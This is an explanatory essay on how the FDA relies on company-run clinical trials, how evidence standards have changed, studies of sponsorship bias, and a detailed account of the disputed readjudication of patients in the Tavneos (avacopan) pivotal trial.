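# Drug regulators' reliance on company trial data and the safeguards built around it

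## How a drug is approved and who produces the evidence

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must first satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and that it works. The company, not the FDA, designs and pays for the studies, collects the results and submits them to the agency's scientists for review. Other regulators, including the European Medicines Agency, work in broadly the same way. The party with the most to gain from approval therefore also produces the evidence for it, and much of drug regulation consists of checks on that evidence.

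### From laboratory to pharmacy

The most important organisation in law for a new painkiller is its sponsor, the company that pays for a trial, is responsible for it and submits the results to the regulator. The sponsor need not have discovered the molecule, as Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note in *An FDA for AI?*, a paper on whether the drug model could govern artificial intelligence. The sponsor first tests the drug on animals to learn which doses do damage and to which organs. It pays for this work and keeps the records.

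Before testing a drug in people, the sponsor sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which sets out the animal findings, the manufacturing method and the plan for the first human trial. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial with an order called a clinical hold. If it raises no objection and an ethics board agrees, the trial can begin. The FDA (2026) has proposed to shorten this step with a pilot programme in which sponsors prepare their first applications with academic medical centres or other research institutions. The agency formally announced the programme in September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*).

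Human testing then runs through three phases. Phase I tests for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. In phase II, the sponsor gives the drug to patients for the first time, perhaps a few hundred, to look for signs of benefit and the right dose. Phase III measures benefit and harm in larger groups and normally includes the pivotal trials, on which the approval decision rests. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020) reviewed FDA files for *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* and found that the median pivotal trial behind approvals in 2015–2017 treated 467 patients and lasted 24 weeks. One such trial may cost the sponsor between $30 million and $150 million, according to estimates that Prasad and Makary (2026) cite in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*.

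Doctors at hospitals and clinics usually treat the patients in a trial, under contract. Many sponsors also hire contract research organisations to run the trial day to day. These firms find the sites, check the records and often manage the database, and they answer to the sponsor, which pays them. Each doctor keeps the medical records of their own patients. Staff at the site copy what the trial needs onto a case report form for each patient, and the data from these forms go into a central database that the sponsor or its contractor controls. A doctor at one site therefore sees only a small part of the trial. The FDA learns of the trials and their results at about the same time as the company, but less precisely, and Carpenter and Ezell add that a sponsor can have access to phase III records that the regulator lacks.

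If the results look good, the sponsor submits a marketing application, the file of evidence for getting the drug approved (in the US, a new drug application or NDA). The file includes manufacturing data, the proposed label and, for each main trial, a clinical study report, which is the sponsor's full internal account and is often thousands of pages long. In the US it also includes participant-level data, the record of each individual in a trial rather than totals and averages. The FDA then has much of what the sponsor has, and its statisticians can rerun the sponsor's analysis, but the public sees little of this evidence.

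FDA physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then review the file. User fees, which the companies pay, help fund this work. A standard review takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application, and a priority review about six. The agency may ask a committee of outside experts for advice but doesn't have to follow it. It then either approves the drug for a stated use or tells the sponsor what the application lacks.

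After the painkiller goes on sale, the FDA can require further trials, often called phase IV, which the sponsor again runs and pays for. Doctors and patients report adverse events, meaning any harm to a patient during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. Many of these reports go first to the company, which must pass them on to the FDA for its national database. The agency also inspects factories and can change the label or get the product off the market.

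### How one trial yields an answer

Suppose the painkiller's pivotal trial enrols 200 patients. A computer randomly assigns each of them to the drug or to a control group, which here takes a placebo, a dummy pill. This randomisation is meant to leave to chance which group gets the younger or less sick patients. If doctors chose, they might give the new drug to the patients most likely to recover. Some control groups take an existing treatment instead of a placebo, which is a harder test for the new drug. Some trials have no control group, and Zhang and colleagues put their share of pivotal trials at 8.5 per cent in 1995–1997 and 17.8 per cent in 2015–2017.

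Blinding keeps patients, doctors and assessors from knowing who received which treatment. This matters a great deal in pain trials because people who know they are taking a new drug tend to report feeling better. The sponsor also names a primary endpoint in advance, the outcome that will decide whether the trial succeeds. For the painkiller, it could be a drop of at least half in the patient's pain score after twelve weeks, which is a change patients feel. Many trials instead use a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory measure such as blood sugar that researchers expect to predict a benefit.

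At the end, 50 of the 100 patients on the drug have reached the endpoint, and 35 of the 100 on placebo. The drug may have caused the gap, or luck may have put more of the patients who would have improved anyway into the first group. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large in the drug's favour if the drug did nothing. The standard test for comparing two proportions puts it at about 0.016, below the customary limit of 0.025 for a pivotal trial, so the painkiller passes. If only 48 patients on the drug had improved, the p-value would have been about 0.031 and the trial would have failed. Since two patients can change the result, so can a choice about whom to leave out or how to score a doubtful case.

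The limit of 0.025 is also the false-positive rate, the share of useless drugs that would pass by luck. If sponsors ran one trial each on 10,000 inert substances, about 250 would pass. If each substance had to pass two independent trials, only about 6 would, because 0.025 times 0.025 is 0.000625. This drop in false positives is the main statistical reason for asking for a second trial. The number of useless drugs that are approved also depends on how many enter trials, so it can't be calculated from the false-positive rate alone.

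### Why the burden of proof lies with the maker

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the product's flavour and appearance but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The 1906 federal law then in force required little more than accurate labelling, as Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*. The FDA could act against the product only because an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. Congress responded by passing the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could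 still start selling the drug if the agency did not object in time.

The second change followed thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from the late 1950s, partly for nausea in pregnancy. It caused severe malformations, often of the limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies. The drug never reached the American market, largely because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking its US sponsor for better safety data. Although the scandal was about safety, it gave the necessary votes to a bill from Senator Estes Kefauver, who had already spent years investigating drugs that were overpriced or did not work. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims, drawn from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations. They also required the FDA to approve a drug explicitly before it could be sold, whereas previously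 a company could start selling if the agency did not object.

The 1962 law used the plural "investigations," which the FDA generally took to mean at least two. In 1997 Congress allowed a single adequate and well-controlled trial to suffice if "confirmatory evidence" supports it. This evidence might be laboratory work on how the drug acts, or results from studies of a related disease. The legal standard has not changed since.

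### How much evidence now suffices

The FDA now approves new drugs on the basis of a single trial more often than it did in 2016. Kaplan, Koong and Irvin (2023) found in *Review of Evidence Supporting 2022 US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approvals* that 24 of the 37 new drugs approved in 2022 rested on a single study, compared with 4 of 20 in 2016. Over the same period, the share of approvals supported by three or more studies fell from 55 to 11 per cent. For 2017, they counted 19 single-study approvals out of 46 in *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* (2023). An update by Narayan and colleagues, from the same research group, put single-trial approvals at 69.4 per cent in 2024 and found that the average number of trials per approval had fallen from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39.

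The 2016 starting figure may be too low. Kaplan and colleagues, working from the FDA's public approval pages and the federal trial registry, found that a fifth of drugs rested on one trial. Zhang and colleagues read the FDA's own review files and counted pivotal trials for each approved use of a drug. They found that the share of uses with at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6 per cent in 1995–1997 to 60.3 per cent a decade later and 52.8 per cent in 2015–2017, which means nearly half of approved uses in the years around 2016 rested on one trial. The share with at least two trials falls in both series, but the longer series looks more like a gradual decline over two decades than a sudden drop.

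Pivotal trials have changed as well as become fewer. Between the first and last of Zhang's periods, the median number of patients in a pivotal trial rose from 277 to 467, and the median length from 11 weeks to 24. The share of pivotal trials that were randomised fell from 93.6 to 82.2 per cent, mainly because more trials had no control group; among trials with one, the rate held steady. Cancer drugs and drugs for rare diseases made up a growing share of approvals, and a rare disease may have too few patients to fill a second large trial. In *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals*, Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues (2022) counted 75 pivotal trials behind 49 products approved in 2020. Nearly half of those trials used a surrogate measure as a primary endpoint.

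Companies sponsored 79 per cent of the 413 registered studies of the 2022 drugs. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research, sponsored less than 1 per cent. Narayan and colleagues report that the industry share rose from 44.6 per cent for drugs approved in 2016 to 80.4 per cent for those approved in 2024. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because university researchers often study a drug after it reaches the market, and they have had eight more years to study the 2016 drugs than the 2024 ones.

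Some people blame the decline on the 21st Century Cures Act, a December 2016 law that encouraged the FDA to be flexible about evidence. Narayan and colleagues do not attribute it to any single policy, and they say their data do not show greater risk to patients.

In February 2026 the FDA's leaders made the practice a policy. Prasad, then head of the agency's biologics centre, and Makary, then its commissioner, announced that one adequate and well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new products. They argued that the two-trial rule suits a world in which companies test inert substances, whereas modern sponsors know how a drug acts on the body before they begin a large trial and can check blood markers and other intermediate signs along the way. BioSpace's *It's Official* linked the change, which was already controversial inside the agency, to the departure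 of at least one high-ranking official.

A hypothetical example shows how much that premise matters. Suppose a trial detects a working drug 90 per cent of the time and wrongly passes a useless one 2.5 per cent of the time. If only one candidate in ten works, single trials of 10,000 candidates would pass 900 good drugs and 225 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes would be false. If half of the candidates work, the false share drops below 3 per cent. Prasad and Makary do not say which share of working candidates is closer to the truth, and it surely differs between, say, targeted cancer drugs and treatments for depression. But they keep the right to demand a second trial where a drug's mechanism is unclear or the outcome is a surrogate.

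The officials' other argument is stronger. A second trial reduces the risk that a drug succeeds by chance, but it doesn't correct a flawed design. If both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment, both can succeed and mislead. The officials think reviewers should instead spend their limited time getting one trial right. Still, a second trial with other doctors and patients can contradict the first, and that check is lost when a sponsor runs only one. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that the officials cited no evidence for their forecast of a surge in drug development. Former senior FDA officials who spoke to Al-Faruque (2026) for *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* were troubled by how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

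The formal text came in June 2026, in the draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*. Under it, a sponsor with one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" result or a strong source of confirmatory evidence. The law firm Latham & Watkins compared the draft with the 2019 version in *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The 2019 version called two trials more convincing than one, while the new draft says only that a second trial "can help". The firm reads the draft largely as a record of existing FDA practice. Comments were due by 22 September 2026, and even a final version would not bind the agency or companies.

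## The case for letting companies test their own drugs

When regulators can approve a drug based on a single trial, more depends on the company that runs it. Governments could test new drugs themselves or hire universities to do it. They leave testing to companies partly to save money and partly because they expect the threat of refusal to make companies test properly.

### What the sponsor knows and the regulator does not

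In drug approval, information asymmetry is the gap between what the company and the regulator know about how well a drug works and what harm it does. Before any patient takes a new painkiller, the company may know that a close chemical relative failed, or that its own scientists had doubts about the dose. During the trials, it also learns which sites are struggling and which ways of analysing the data its staff considered and dropped. The regulator learns what is in the file and whatever else it thinks to ask for. It does have one advantage, which is that it sees confidential files from many companies, while each company sees only its own.

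Even an honest sponsor knows more about its drug than the regulator does. This problem is distinct from fraud, which requires deliberate deception, and from regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. A captured regulator could read every record and still approve a bad drug. A sponsor can also tilt a trial without hiding anything, for example by testing its drug against a weak rival under a plan that the regulator has read.

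The sponsor, or people working for it, can bend the evidence at six stages:

- Design: the sponsor picks a comparison that is easy to beat, or patients who are unusually likely to respond.
- Conduct: staff find out who is taking the drug and treat those patients differently.
- Recording: a trial site leaves a side effect off the case report form or gives it a milder name.
- Analysis: the sponsor changes who counts, or how to score them, after seeing results, the stage at issue in the dispute over the vasculitis drug Tavneos.
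- Submission: the sponsor leaves unwelcome data out of the marketing application.
- Publication: the sponsor sends its successful trials to journals and keeps quiet about the others.

### The argument for reliance

The simplest argument is that the party that stands to profit should pay for the trials. Trials are expensive and most candidates fail. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for an industry-funded phase III trial. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) had reliable records for 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing over some three decades. Companies had submitted only 2,789 of them, or 16.7 per cent, to the FDA. If taxpayers funded the testing, they would also pay for the drugs that never got that far. However, a government could charge companies for the trials and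 hire someone else to run them. Patients and insurers already repay much of the cost through drug prices.

Supporters also expect companies to test their drugs more when a regulator can refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a regulator usually wants more proof than a company would want before launching a product. The company therefore has to keep testing and follow the regulator's methods. But in *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) use a mathematical model to show that a company bearing the whole cost of research may respond to a stricter standard by abandoning doubtful drugs sooner, including some that work.

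Sponsors would also struggle to keep a phase III trial secret in the United States. They need the FDA's consent to begin, and hundreds of patients, doctors and ethics board members know about the trial. This makes it harder to run five trials and show the regulator only the best one. Carpenter and Ezell count this visibility among the conditions that drug-style approval of AI would also have to meet. However, a regulator can know that a trial is under way without knowing what happens in it, such as whether a nurse writes down the wrong pain score.

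Companies also have to come back to the same regulator with their next drug. New drugs earn more than old ones, partly because patents expire, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a good reputation with the regulator can make those approvals more likely and faster. The incentive to protect that reputation is much weaker for a start-up whose only asset is one drug. At a company of any size, it discourages only the misconduct that managers expect the regulator to discover.

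Finally, later checks are supposed to catch what the first review misses. The regulator can demand new trials, collect reports of adverse events and get a drug off the market. These checks can be slow. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 until September 2004, when it withdrew the drug after a trial in patients with colon polyps found twice the rate of heart attacks and strokes seen in the control group. Carpenter and Ting cite a disputed memorandum in which an FDA epidemiologist, David Graham, attributed 27,000 to 55,000 deaths to the use of Vioxx instead of similar drugs. Later checks are even less likely to catch a drug that is harmless but useless, because people seldom file a report when a patient fails to get better.

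### Two models of approval

Carpenter and Ting modeled part of this argument as a game between a company and a regulator. Neither knows the drug's true quality, but the company has a private estimate of it, which is either high or low. The regulator knows only how common each kind of drug is, and it sets a higher bar for approval than the company would. The company moves first and can run a trial, submit the drug or withdraw it. It can run at most two trials. Each trial costs money and either succeeds or fails, and the regulator sees the result. Once the company submits the drug, the regulator approves or refuses it.

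An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the regulator requires a drug to have at least a 0.32 chance of succeeding in a trial. The company privately estimates this chance at 0.30 for a strong candidate and 0.20 for a weak one, with as much confidence as ten earlier observations would give. One successful trial raises these estimates to 0.36 and 0.27, so the strong drug now meets the standard, while the weak one needs a second success. But if half of all candidates are strong, the drugs that succeed once average about 0.33, so the regulator approves them all. Companies with weak drugs therefore also submit after one success, and four in ten of the drugs approved at this point fall short of the standard.

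If only a quarter of candidates are strong, the average after one success is about 0.30, and the regulator can't approve them all. It either refuses some of them more or less at random or requires a second trial. This can deter companies from submitting the worst drugs, but it works less well for drugs just below the bar, and some good drugs are rejected. Carpenter and Ting note that a regulator who knew the company's estimate and could run its own experiments would make neither mistake. That is the best theoretical argument against relying on company data, although it doesn't address who would pay for those experiments.

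The model also implies, oddly, that the effect of company size on bad approvals depends on how long a drug is tested. After short testing, bad approvals should be more common for firms that can run trials cheaply, which tend to be large. After long testing, they should be more common for small firms, because a small firm's willingness to keep paying for trials makes the regulator more trusting. Carpenter and Ting checked this prediction against FDA decisions and found consistent support for it.

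Henry and Ottaviani leave out the private estimate. In their model the company and the regulator start with the same belief and see the same results as they arrive, but they want different things. The company gains from any approval, while the regulator gains only if the drug is good and loses if it is bad. The company pays for the research and drops the drug if the results become too discouraging. The authors compare three sets of rules, which they match loosely to periods of American history:

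| Period | Who decides when there is enough evidence | What follows in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1938 | The company, which makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer | It stops as soon as the evidence barely justifies approval |
| After 1938 | The regulator, which can keep asking for more | The bar rises, and the company gives up on doubtful drugs earlier |
| After 1962 | The regulator, which fixes the bar before research starts | The bar is lower than under the 1938 rules, and the company tests doubtful drugs for longer |

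Both sides do better when the regulator sets the standard of evidence in advance than when it can keep asking for more. If research were free and delay harmless, a fixed standard would produce perfect decisions, while the pre-1938 rules would let through too many bad drugs. But when research costs money and delay does harm, the company gives up too early under all three sets of rules, because it pays for research that also benefits the regulator and patients. Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is costly enough, society can do better by letting the company decide when to stop.

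I would not read that last result as a case for going back to the drug rules of 1937. In both models, everyone sees the true result of every experiment, so neither can settle the question.

 Neither company can mislabel a side effect or leave out a trial.

### How far sponsorship shifts the results

The best-known review of real trials is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network of researchers who pool medical studies. They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report a favourable result on effectiveness (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence moderate for results and low for conclusions.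 They had too little data to say anything useful about harms.

The sponsored studies did about as well as other studies on randomisation and follow-up, and they more often had adequate blinding. A reader using a standard checklist would therefore miss whatever produced the difference. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, complained in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2017) that researchers had no standard tool that counts industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

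An innocent explanation for the better results in company-funded trials is that companies spend their money on drugs they expect to work. Oostrom (2024) tested this in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different funders. In the 1990s and 2000s, for example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved. Oostrom found that companies do fund better drugs and also choose weaker competitors, but neither can explain why trials comparing the same two treatments had different results.

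Most of that gap seems to arise at the publication stage. When Oostrom added estimates for missing unpublished trials, the effect shrank by 50 to 90 per cent, depending on how many she assumed were missing. The design features she could measure, such as dose and length, explained about 4 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Selective publication is less of a problem for the FDA than for doctors who rely on journals, because those doctors see mainly the successes, while the agency also receives failed trials in the marketing application. Most of the trials in her sample also came out after approval, so they provide little direct evidence about the data the FDA used to make its decisions.

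Other comparisons of like with like have found smaller effects. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled comparisons covering 2,725 trials and found no clear overall link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's benefit. But studies that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial did find a link, with the benefit exaggerated by 12 per cent on average. A larger project by many of the same researchers, described in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, has a preliminary estimate of 10 per cent for commercial funding in general. In heart medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports no association, but only 12 per cent of its trials lacked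 industry funding, which left few to compare with the rest.

An exaggeration of 10 or 12 per cent would not make a useless drug look impressive, but it could easily matter for a borderline drug, like the painkiller that passes or fails on the results of two patients.

### Trials run with public money

The obvious alternative is to take trials away from companies. The best example in its favour is RECOVERY, a publicly funded trial of Covid-19 treatments that researchers at the University of Oxford began in March 2020. They randomised patients in ordinary British hospitals, asked staff for very little paperwork and counted deaths within 28 days. By June they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap old steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third, and that hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were already prescribing, did not save lives. No company stood to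 earn much from the dexamethasone result, so a company probably would not have paid for the trial.

RECOVERY had advantages that most drug trials lack. The disease was common, a national health service ran the hospitals, and doctors already knew a good deal about the first drugs tested. The trial measured deaths, so it mattered little that patients and doctors knew who was getting which treatment. That knowledge would ruin a trial of a painkiller, because patients report their own pain.

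A rich country could pay for pivotal trials itself or charge the companies for them, though the cost would be high. At $30 million to $150 million each, one trial for each of the 37 new drugs approved in 2022 would have cost between $1.1 billion and $5.6 billion, and trials of drugs that failed would have added to that. Officials would also have to decide which drugs to test first, and a company whose drug had to wait would lose time on its patent.

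Public funding would not remove every motive to distort results, either. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician who helped expose the harm done by thalidomide, later became convinced that another drug, Debendox, also caused birth defects. He falsified data to support this claim and lost his medical licence. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejcikova, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case, but notes that evidence on how often non-financial motives distort research is limited.

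Public trials therefore seem most useful where companies have little reason to run their own, as with old drugs and direct comparisons between rival treatments. For new drugs, Oostrom would let companies keep sponsoring trials but require them to publish every result, according to Drug Discovery News.

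## Fixing the analysis before the results are known

If the invented painkiller's trial had failed with 48 successes, the sponsor could probably have found the extra successes it needed, for example by deciding to accept pain scores that arrived a day late. Prespecification means making such decisions in writing before anyone knows how they will affect the result. The decisions may still be poor, but nobody can have made them because they help the drug.

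Without prespecification, the stated false-positive rate no longer holds. If a company measures ten unrelated outcomes in a trial of an inert substance and can report whichever looks best, the chance that at least one passes the 0.025 limit is about 22 per cent. Choosing among different ways of scoring a single outcome raises the risk too, but by less, because the scoring methods overlap a good deal.

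### What the sponsor fixes in advance

The sponsor writes the protocol, the plan for the trial, before enrolling anyone. It covers who can take part, which treatments they get, when doctors examine them and what the primary endpoint is. Because the endpoint is set in advance, a company whose painkiller fails to reduce pain can't claim afterward that the trial's main aim was to improve sleep. Sponsors can amend the protocol while the trial is running, and often do.

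The statistical analysis plan adds details such as which patients to include, what to assume about those who drop out and which test to use. It keeps the sponsor from trying several analyses and reporting the most favorable one. The sponsor can finish the plan late in the trial, as long as nobody involved has seen results by treatment group.

Some outcomes take judgement, such as whether a patient's joint pain comes from the disease under study or from gout. Sponsors often give these decisions to an adjudication committee of doctors, who work under a charter. The charter lists the records the doctors will see and keeps them blinded to treatment so that they can't favour the drug. It also limits when they can reopen a case, so that the sponsor can't appeal only the decisions it dislikes.

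The next step is database lock, after which nobody may change the data and the statisticians can learn the treatment assignments. Before the lock, staff track down missing forms, compare entries with medical records and settle queries without knowing who took the drug, so they can't target their corrections at one of the two groups.

Trial registration is a separate safeguard that publicly records that a trial exists and what it will measure. The trial behind the vasculitis drug Tavneos (avacopan) was registered, but its entry could not have revealed the problem that regulators later found, because the company kept the same endpoint throughout and changed the scores of nine patients.

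### The trial behind Tavneos

ANCA-associated vasculitis is a rare disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels, often in the kidneys and lungs. Doctors treat it with drugs that suppress the immune system and with steroids such as prednisone, which can cause diabetes, fractures and other harm. ChemoCentryx, a Californian company with fewer than 200 employees, developed avacopan in the hope that patients would need much less steroid treatment.

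The company's one pivotal trial, ADVOCATE, randomised 331 patients to avacopan or to a gradually reduced course of prednisone, and everyone also took standard background drugs. Patients were in remission if they scored zero on a checklist of vasculitis symptoms and had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Steroids for another condition, such as an allergic reaction, did not rule a patient out. The two primary endpoints were remission at week 26 and remission sustained until week 52, and a blinded committee decided whether each patient had reached them.

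The FDA approved Tavneos in October 2021. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx a year later for $3.7 billion, and sales of the drug reached $459 million in 2025, according to pharmaphorum's *Amgen baulks at FDA request to withdraw Tavneos*. On 27 April 2026 the agency wrote to Amgen that ChemoCentryx staff had manipulated the trial's results. The letter, FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), describes what happened after the trial ended.

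### Between the two locks

Medpace, the contract research organisation, completed its checks and locked the database on 5 November 2019, then unblinded the data for a few authorised people. Three days later ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer, Pirow Bekker, received the results. They did not show that avacopan was better than prednisone at week 52, because the p-value was 0.1025 and the limit was 0.05. This p-value is two-sided, meaning it counts differences in either direction, so its limit of 0.05 corresponds to the 0.025 used for the painkiller.

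The FDA's notice in the Federal Register quotes the emails that followed. On 9 November Bekker asked Huibin Yue, the company's director of biostatistics, to verify the week 52 result with an outside consultant, Chao Wang. "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here," he wrote. Medpace checked the committee's decisions in the database against the paper forms and reported on 12 November that it had found nothing wrong. Wang confirmed the analysis the same day.

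Yue then searched the unblinded data for patients with a symptom score of zero and recent steroid use whom the committee had judged not to be in remission. He and Bekker also checked how the committee had handled patients who missed scheduled visits. They chose nine patients for readjudication, six from the avacopan group and three from the prednisone group.

On 13 November, before anyone had re-judged a patient, Yue asked Wang to rerun the analysis assuming that five of the six avacopan patients would become successes at week 52 and that none of the prednisone patients would. Wang replied that the result was now statistically significant. The next day Medpace sent the nine files to the committee's chair, David Jayne, with a table that pointed him to the relevant facts in each case, such as steroid use. Jayne did not know which treatment the patients had received. He reclassified five avacopan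 patients as in sustained remission, the same number as in Wang's rerun.

The second database lock followed on 20 November. This time the p-value was 0.0132, and ChemoCentryx included only this analysis in its July 2020 marketing application.

### Why five patients were enough

The analysis included 166 patients in the avacopan group and 164 in the prednisone group. In the published results, 109 avacopan patients (65.7 per cent) and 90 prednisone patients (54.9 per cent) were in sustained remission at week 52. Had the five patients not been reclassified, the avacopan figure would have been 104 (62.7 per cent). The reclassification therefore raised the avacopan rate by 3 percentage points and left the prednisone rate unchanged.

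With groups of this size, chance alone often produces a gap of several points. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from trial to trial, was about 5 points. To pass, a drug needs a gap of about twice that, or 10 points. Avacopan's lead was 7.8 points at the first lock and 10.8 at the second. The simple test used for the painkiller gives two-sided p-values of about 0.15 and 0.045 for these leads. ChemoCentryx's planned analysis, which also accounted for differences between patients, such as whether the disease was new or had returned, produced lower p-values in both cases. With either method, the five patients changed the result from not significant to significant.

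### Why a blinded judge did not remove the bias

Blinding protected Jayne's decisions about the nine patients, but he had no say in which patients he saw. Suppose a drug does nothing, and 50 of the 100 patients in each group truly recover. In each group, the committee mistakenly scores five recovered patients as failures and five unrecovered patients as successes. These mistakes cancel out, so the committee still counts 50 recoveries in each group.

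The sponsor now sends back only the five recovered patients in the drug group whom the committee scored as failures. An honest, blinded judge corrects all five, and the drug leads by 55 recoveries to 50. The new comparison is wrong even though every correction is right, because nobody has looked for mistakes that raised the drug group's count or lowered the control group's.

The search in November 2019 had a similar bias. Bekker and Yue selected only patients whom they thought the committee had wrongly denied remission. According to the FDA's account in the Federal Register, their method would have missed patients whom the committee had wrongly counted as successes, for instance because it had overlooked a relapse. The three prednisone patients could not have changed the week 52 comparison, because two had left the trial too early to count and the third had taken steroids that ruled out sustained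 remission. The company did not ask for new week 52 decisions on these three.

The decision to search for errors was also biased. The FDA thinks Bekker and Yue would probably not have looked for any if the first result had been positive. A company that rechecks its scores only after a failure gives a useless drug a second chance to pass, without ever putting a positive result through the same check.

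### How the first lock came to light

The FDA had doubts about the trial from the start. Its reviewers asked ChemoCentryx how the committee had decided on remission, why its symptom scores differed from those of the patients' own doctors, and who had taken extra steroids and why. The company answered with the committee's final decisions and did not mention that it had asked for changes to some of them.

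On 9 December 2020 the agency asked when the company had finalised its documents and unblinded the data. Some analyses in the statistical analysis plan differed from those in the protocol, and reviewers worried that someone had rewritten the plan after seeing results. That worry was unfounded, because the plan was dated 28 October 2019, before either database lock. But the company's reply mentioned only "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019", and left out the lock and unblinding of 5 November. The clinical study report also gave only the 20 November date.

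FDA statisticians also reran the main analysis and got the company's result, as they were almost certain to, because they used the data as they stood after the second lock. The agency's primary review team still recommended against approval, and its outside advisers voted only 10 to 8 that the benefits outweighed the risks. Two senior officials overruled the team, partly because of the week 52 result.

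The first lock became public through a lawsuit. Investors sued ChemoCentryx in May 2021, alleging that it had misled them about the drug, and their lawyers obtained internal documents through discovery. On 29 May 2025 the lawyers filed a report by their hired expert, Marc Walton, describing the first analysis and the choice of the nine patients. They sent the report to the FDA, which questioned Amgen in July. The FDA says Amgen's reply in August confirmed the key facts, although Amgen maintained that the new decisions were proper.

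The company nevertheless won in court on 15 August 2025. The judge granted it summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, because the investors had not shown that the statements they challenged were false. A securities case is about particular statements to investors, so a judge can reject it without deciding whether a clinical trial was sound or a marketing application was complete. The FDA notes that the opinion did not address the alleged manipulation.

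The investors still got a $69 million settlement, which a federal judge preliminarily approved in June 2026, according to Law360's *Judge Gives First OK To $69M ChemoCentryx Deal*. The settlement does not establish that the investors were right, since a defendant that wins summary judgment may still pay to avoid the risk of an appeal. The FDA's accusations in April may have made that risk look larger to the company, but this is a guess about its motives.

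### Amgen's defence

Amgen (2026) filed its full reply on 23 July, conceding that it would have handled the readjudication differently and calling it unfortunate that ChemoCentryx did not tell the FDA. But it denies that anyone manipulated the results. Amgen says the committee had misapplied the trial's written rules and Jayne corrected the mistakes without altering any clinical data. According to the reply, six of the nine patients had taken steroids for conditions other than vasculitis, which the rules allowed. Three patients, including one of those six, had attended unscheduled visits that should have counted. The remaining patient's result was a data-entry error. Other patients with permitted steroid use had already been counted as in remission, so Amgen argues that the corrections made the scoring more consistent.

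The best evidence for the company dates from before the unblinding. In October 2019, Medpace pointed out four of the nine patients to Bekker, and he agreed that they could count as in remission. Nobody sent their cases back to the committee at the time. This makes it hard to argue that the company invented all its objections after seeing the result. However, only two of those four were among the five patients who changed the week 52 result. A third member of the five, patient 534-001, weakens the company's case. Bekker had classed this patient as a non-responder at a blinded meeting in October and changed his position only after the unblinding.

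Amgen and the FDA also disagree about the committee's charter, though both cite the same section. Amgen points to a passage that let the sponsor attach questions and comments to the lists of data changes sent to the chair. The FDA replies that the charter allowed new decisions only when a trial site had changed its data, which had not happened here, and that it barred changes to the database after the lock. On the wording, the FDA seems to have the better case, although it concedes that one of the clauses it cites appears to cover only lists of symptom scores. The FDA also criticises the steroid rules, which told doctors to avoid extra steroids as far as possible but allowed any dose for other conditions. Rules drafted this loosely make it easier for a sponsor to dispute their meaning later.

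Amgen's main new evidence is a readjudication of the whole trial. It hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, whose doctors judged the patients again without knowing their treatments or the earlier decisions. They reviewed successes as well as failures, so their review was not selective like the 2019 search.

| Week 52 decisions | Sustained remission, avacopan | Sustained remission, prednisone | Two-sided p-value |
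|---|---|---|---|
| First lock, 5 November 2019 | 62.7% | 54.9% | 0.1025 |
| Second lock, 20 November 2019 | 65.7% | 54.9% | 0.0132 |
| Duke, 2026 | 61.4% | 52.4% | about 0.056 |

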